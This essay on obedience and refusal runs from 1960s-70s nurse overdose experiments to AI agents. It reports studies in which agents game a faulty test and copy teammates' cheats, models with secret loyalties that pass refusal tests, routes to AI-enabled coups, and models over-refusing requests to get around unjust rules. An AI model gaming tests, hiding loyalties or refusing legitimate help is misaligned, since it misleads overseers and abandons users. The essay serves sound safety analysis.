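Two hospital experiments suggest how much it can matter whether people have colleagues to turn to. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling's team had a caller posing as a doctor they didn't know telephone 22 nurses on their wards and order twice the maximum labeled dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules didn't allow telephone orders from unknown doctors. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug, which was harmless, before an observer stopped them.

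In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment, but they used a drug the nurses knew (Valium), had the caller use the name of a doctor at the hospital, and let the nurses speak to one another. Only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose as ordered.

Obedience fell from 95% to 11%, too much to be due to chance, but we can't tell how much of the fall came from being able to consult colleagues. Nurses who know a drug can recognize a dangerous dose without asking anyone. Eleven years also passed between the studies, and nurses may have become more willing to challenge doctors. To isolate the effect of consultation, an experiment would have to use the same drug for every nurse and let only half of them consult anyone.

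If colleagues do explain much of the difference, an AI that replaces most of a ward's or a plant's staff could make the remaining people more obedient, even if the AI never takes part in anything harmful. The employee on the night shift would have no colleague to ask whether the order sounded right. She could ask the AI, and if it had the facts, it might be better than a colleague at spotting an overdose or a missing pressure reading. But it would be a worse substitute if she needed someone willing to go to the manager with her.

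### Cheating and warnings among AI agents

AI agents that work together can also influence one another. Two studies from November 2026 gave agents programming tasks with a faulty test that honest code couldn't pass. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

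Objections also spread if agents made them openly. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In one experiment with smaller teams, when there was no warning, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But in another experiment, an honest agent only left a note in the work record that it had stopped, and copying hardly changed. This resembles the difference between Milgram's rebels, who argued with the experimenter, and Burger's, who left quietly. However, the agents may simply have given the chat more weight than the record. Warnings were also much less effective after the system had accepted the cheat, when 82% of agents still cheated.

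In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) compared how often AI agents cheated beside a teammate that admitted cheating, one that honestly reported the faulty test, and one that stayed silent. Milgram's experiments lacked the comparison with a silent teammate. Across seven models, 62.9% of agents cheated beside a silent teammate, 66.2% beside one that admitted cheating and 55.7% beside an honest one. Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek's model cheated 78% of the time beside a silent teammate, 98% beside one that admitted cheating and 45% beside an honest one. Two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did.

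These agents broke a rule about code without being ordered to, but the results are still relevant to the chain of five. If the copies can read one another's work, one copy's compliance may lead the others to comply, even if each would have decided differently alone. The four copies could then amount to a single decision. Using models from different companies would help only if some of them keep refusing when the others comply.

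### The "many hands" argument

The same reasoning applies to governments, where the order might be to fire on protesters or ignore an election. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, says that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse. The document therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that such attempts require, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

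In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson, who researches this danger, describes three routes to power: a coup within the existing armed forces, a private group that builds its own AI-controlled forces, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. All three depend on AI reducing the need for human participation. He also warns that developers could give an AI secret loyalties, which would be hard to detect. Such an AI might refuse harmful orders from everyone except one person, and it would then pass most tests of whether it refuses them.

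An AI that refuses could preserve the check, but the check would depend on one model rather than many people. A leader who relies on ten thousand soldiers has to win over or frighten most of them, since each may have a reason to hold back. If the soldiers are replaced by copies of a model, the copies all share the same training, so whoever changes the model changes all of them. The four copies in the chain of five therefore made one decision between them, although they did the work of four people.

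The main objection is that developers decide what a model refuses, while a soldier or clerk has a conscience of their own. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tested 12 models and found that a single new release moved one of them into a different category of compliance. It concludes that compliance is a matter of design. Köbis's team found that people who give instructions prefer compliant agents. When participants could choose agents by their past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. A leader who can choose among models could likewise pick a compliant one.

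*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that Anthropic's constitution doesn't govern the models the company supplies to the US Department of Defense, so the promise to refuse is missing where it matters most. The paper acknowledges that Anthropic has resisted the government more forcefully than any other major AI company, but argues that questions such as whether AI should pick bombing targets shouldn't depend on one chief executive's courage.

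Models may also refuse the wrong people. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. They engaged with the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases, but often still declined to help. A conscientious employee might help a colleague get around a rule against reporting accidents to the inspector. A model that refuses out of respect for rules in general would leave the colleague without help and strengthen whoever wrote the rule.

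The objection is strongest against relying on AI refusals alone. A model's refusals aren't worthless just because they have an outside source. People's consciences also come from their upbringing and training, and armies work hard to make soldiers obey. If a developer has trained a model to refuse to help with a coup, the plotters need the developer's cooperation, a way around the training or another model. Getting any of these takes time and may involve people who object. The protection is weaker if the plotters include the developer or can run an open-weight model on their own computers.

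Outsiders can test some of this in advance. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much models help users who seek to shift power, and whether that help depends on the user's nationality, the language of the request, the people it affects or whether the user is an AI. Such differences would suggest that a model's refusals protect some people better than others. Even if a model refuses everyone equally, a manager whose AI declines to falsify the record can still look for someone else to do it, and the employee he asks next may not know that the AI refused. Anthropic's constitution, for instance, says that its absolute prohibitions limit what Claude does itself and don't require it to prevent others from doing the same harm.
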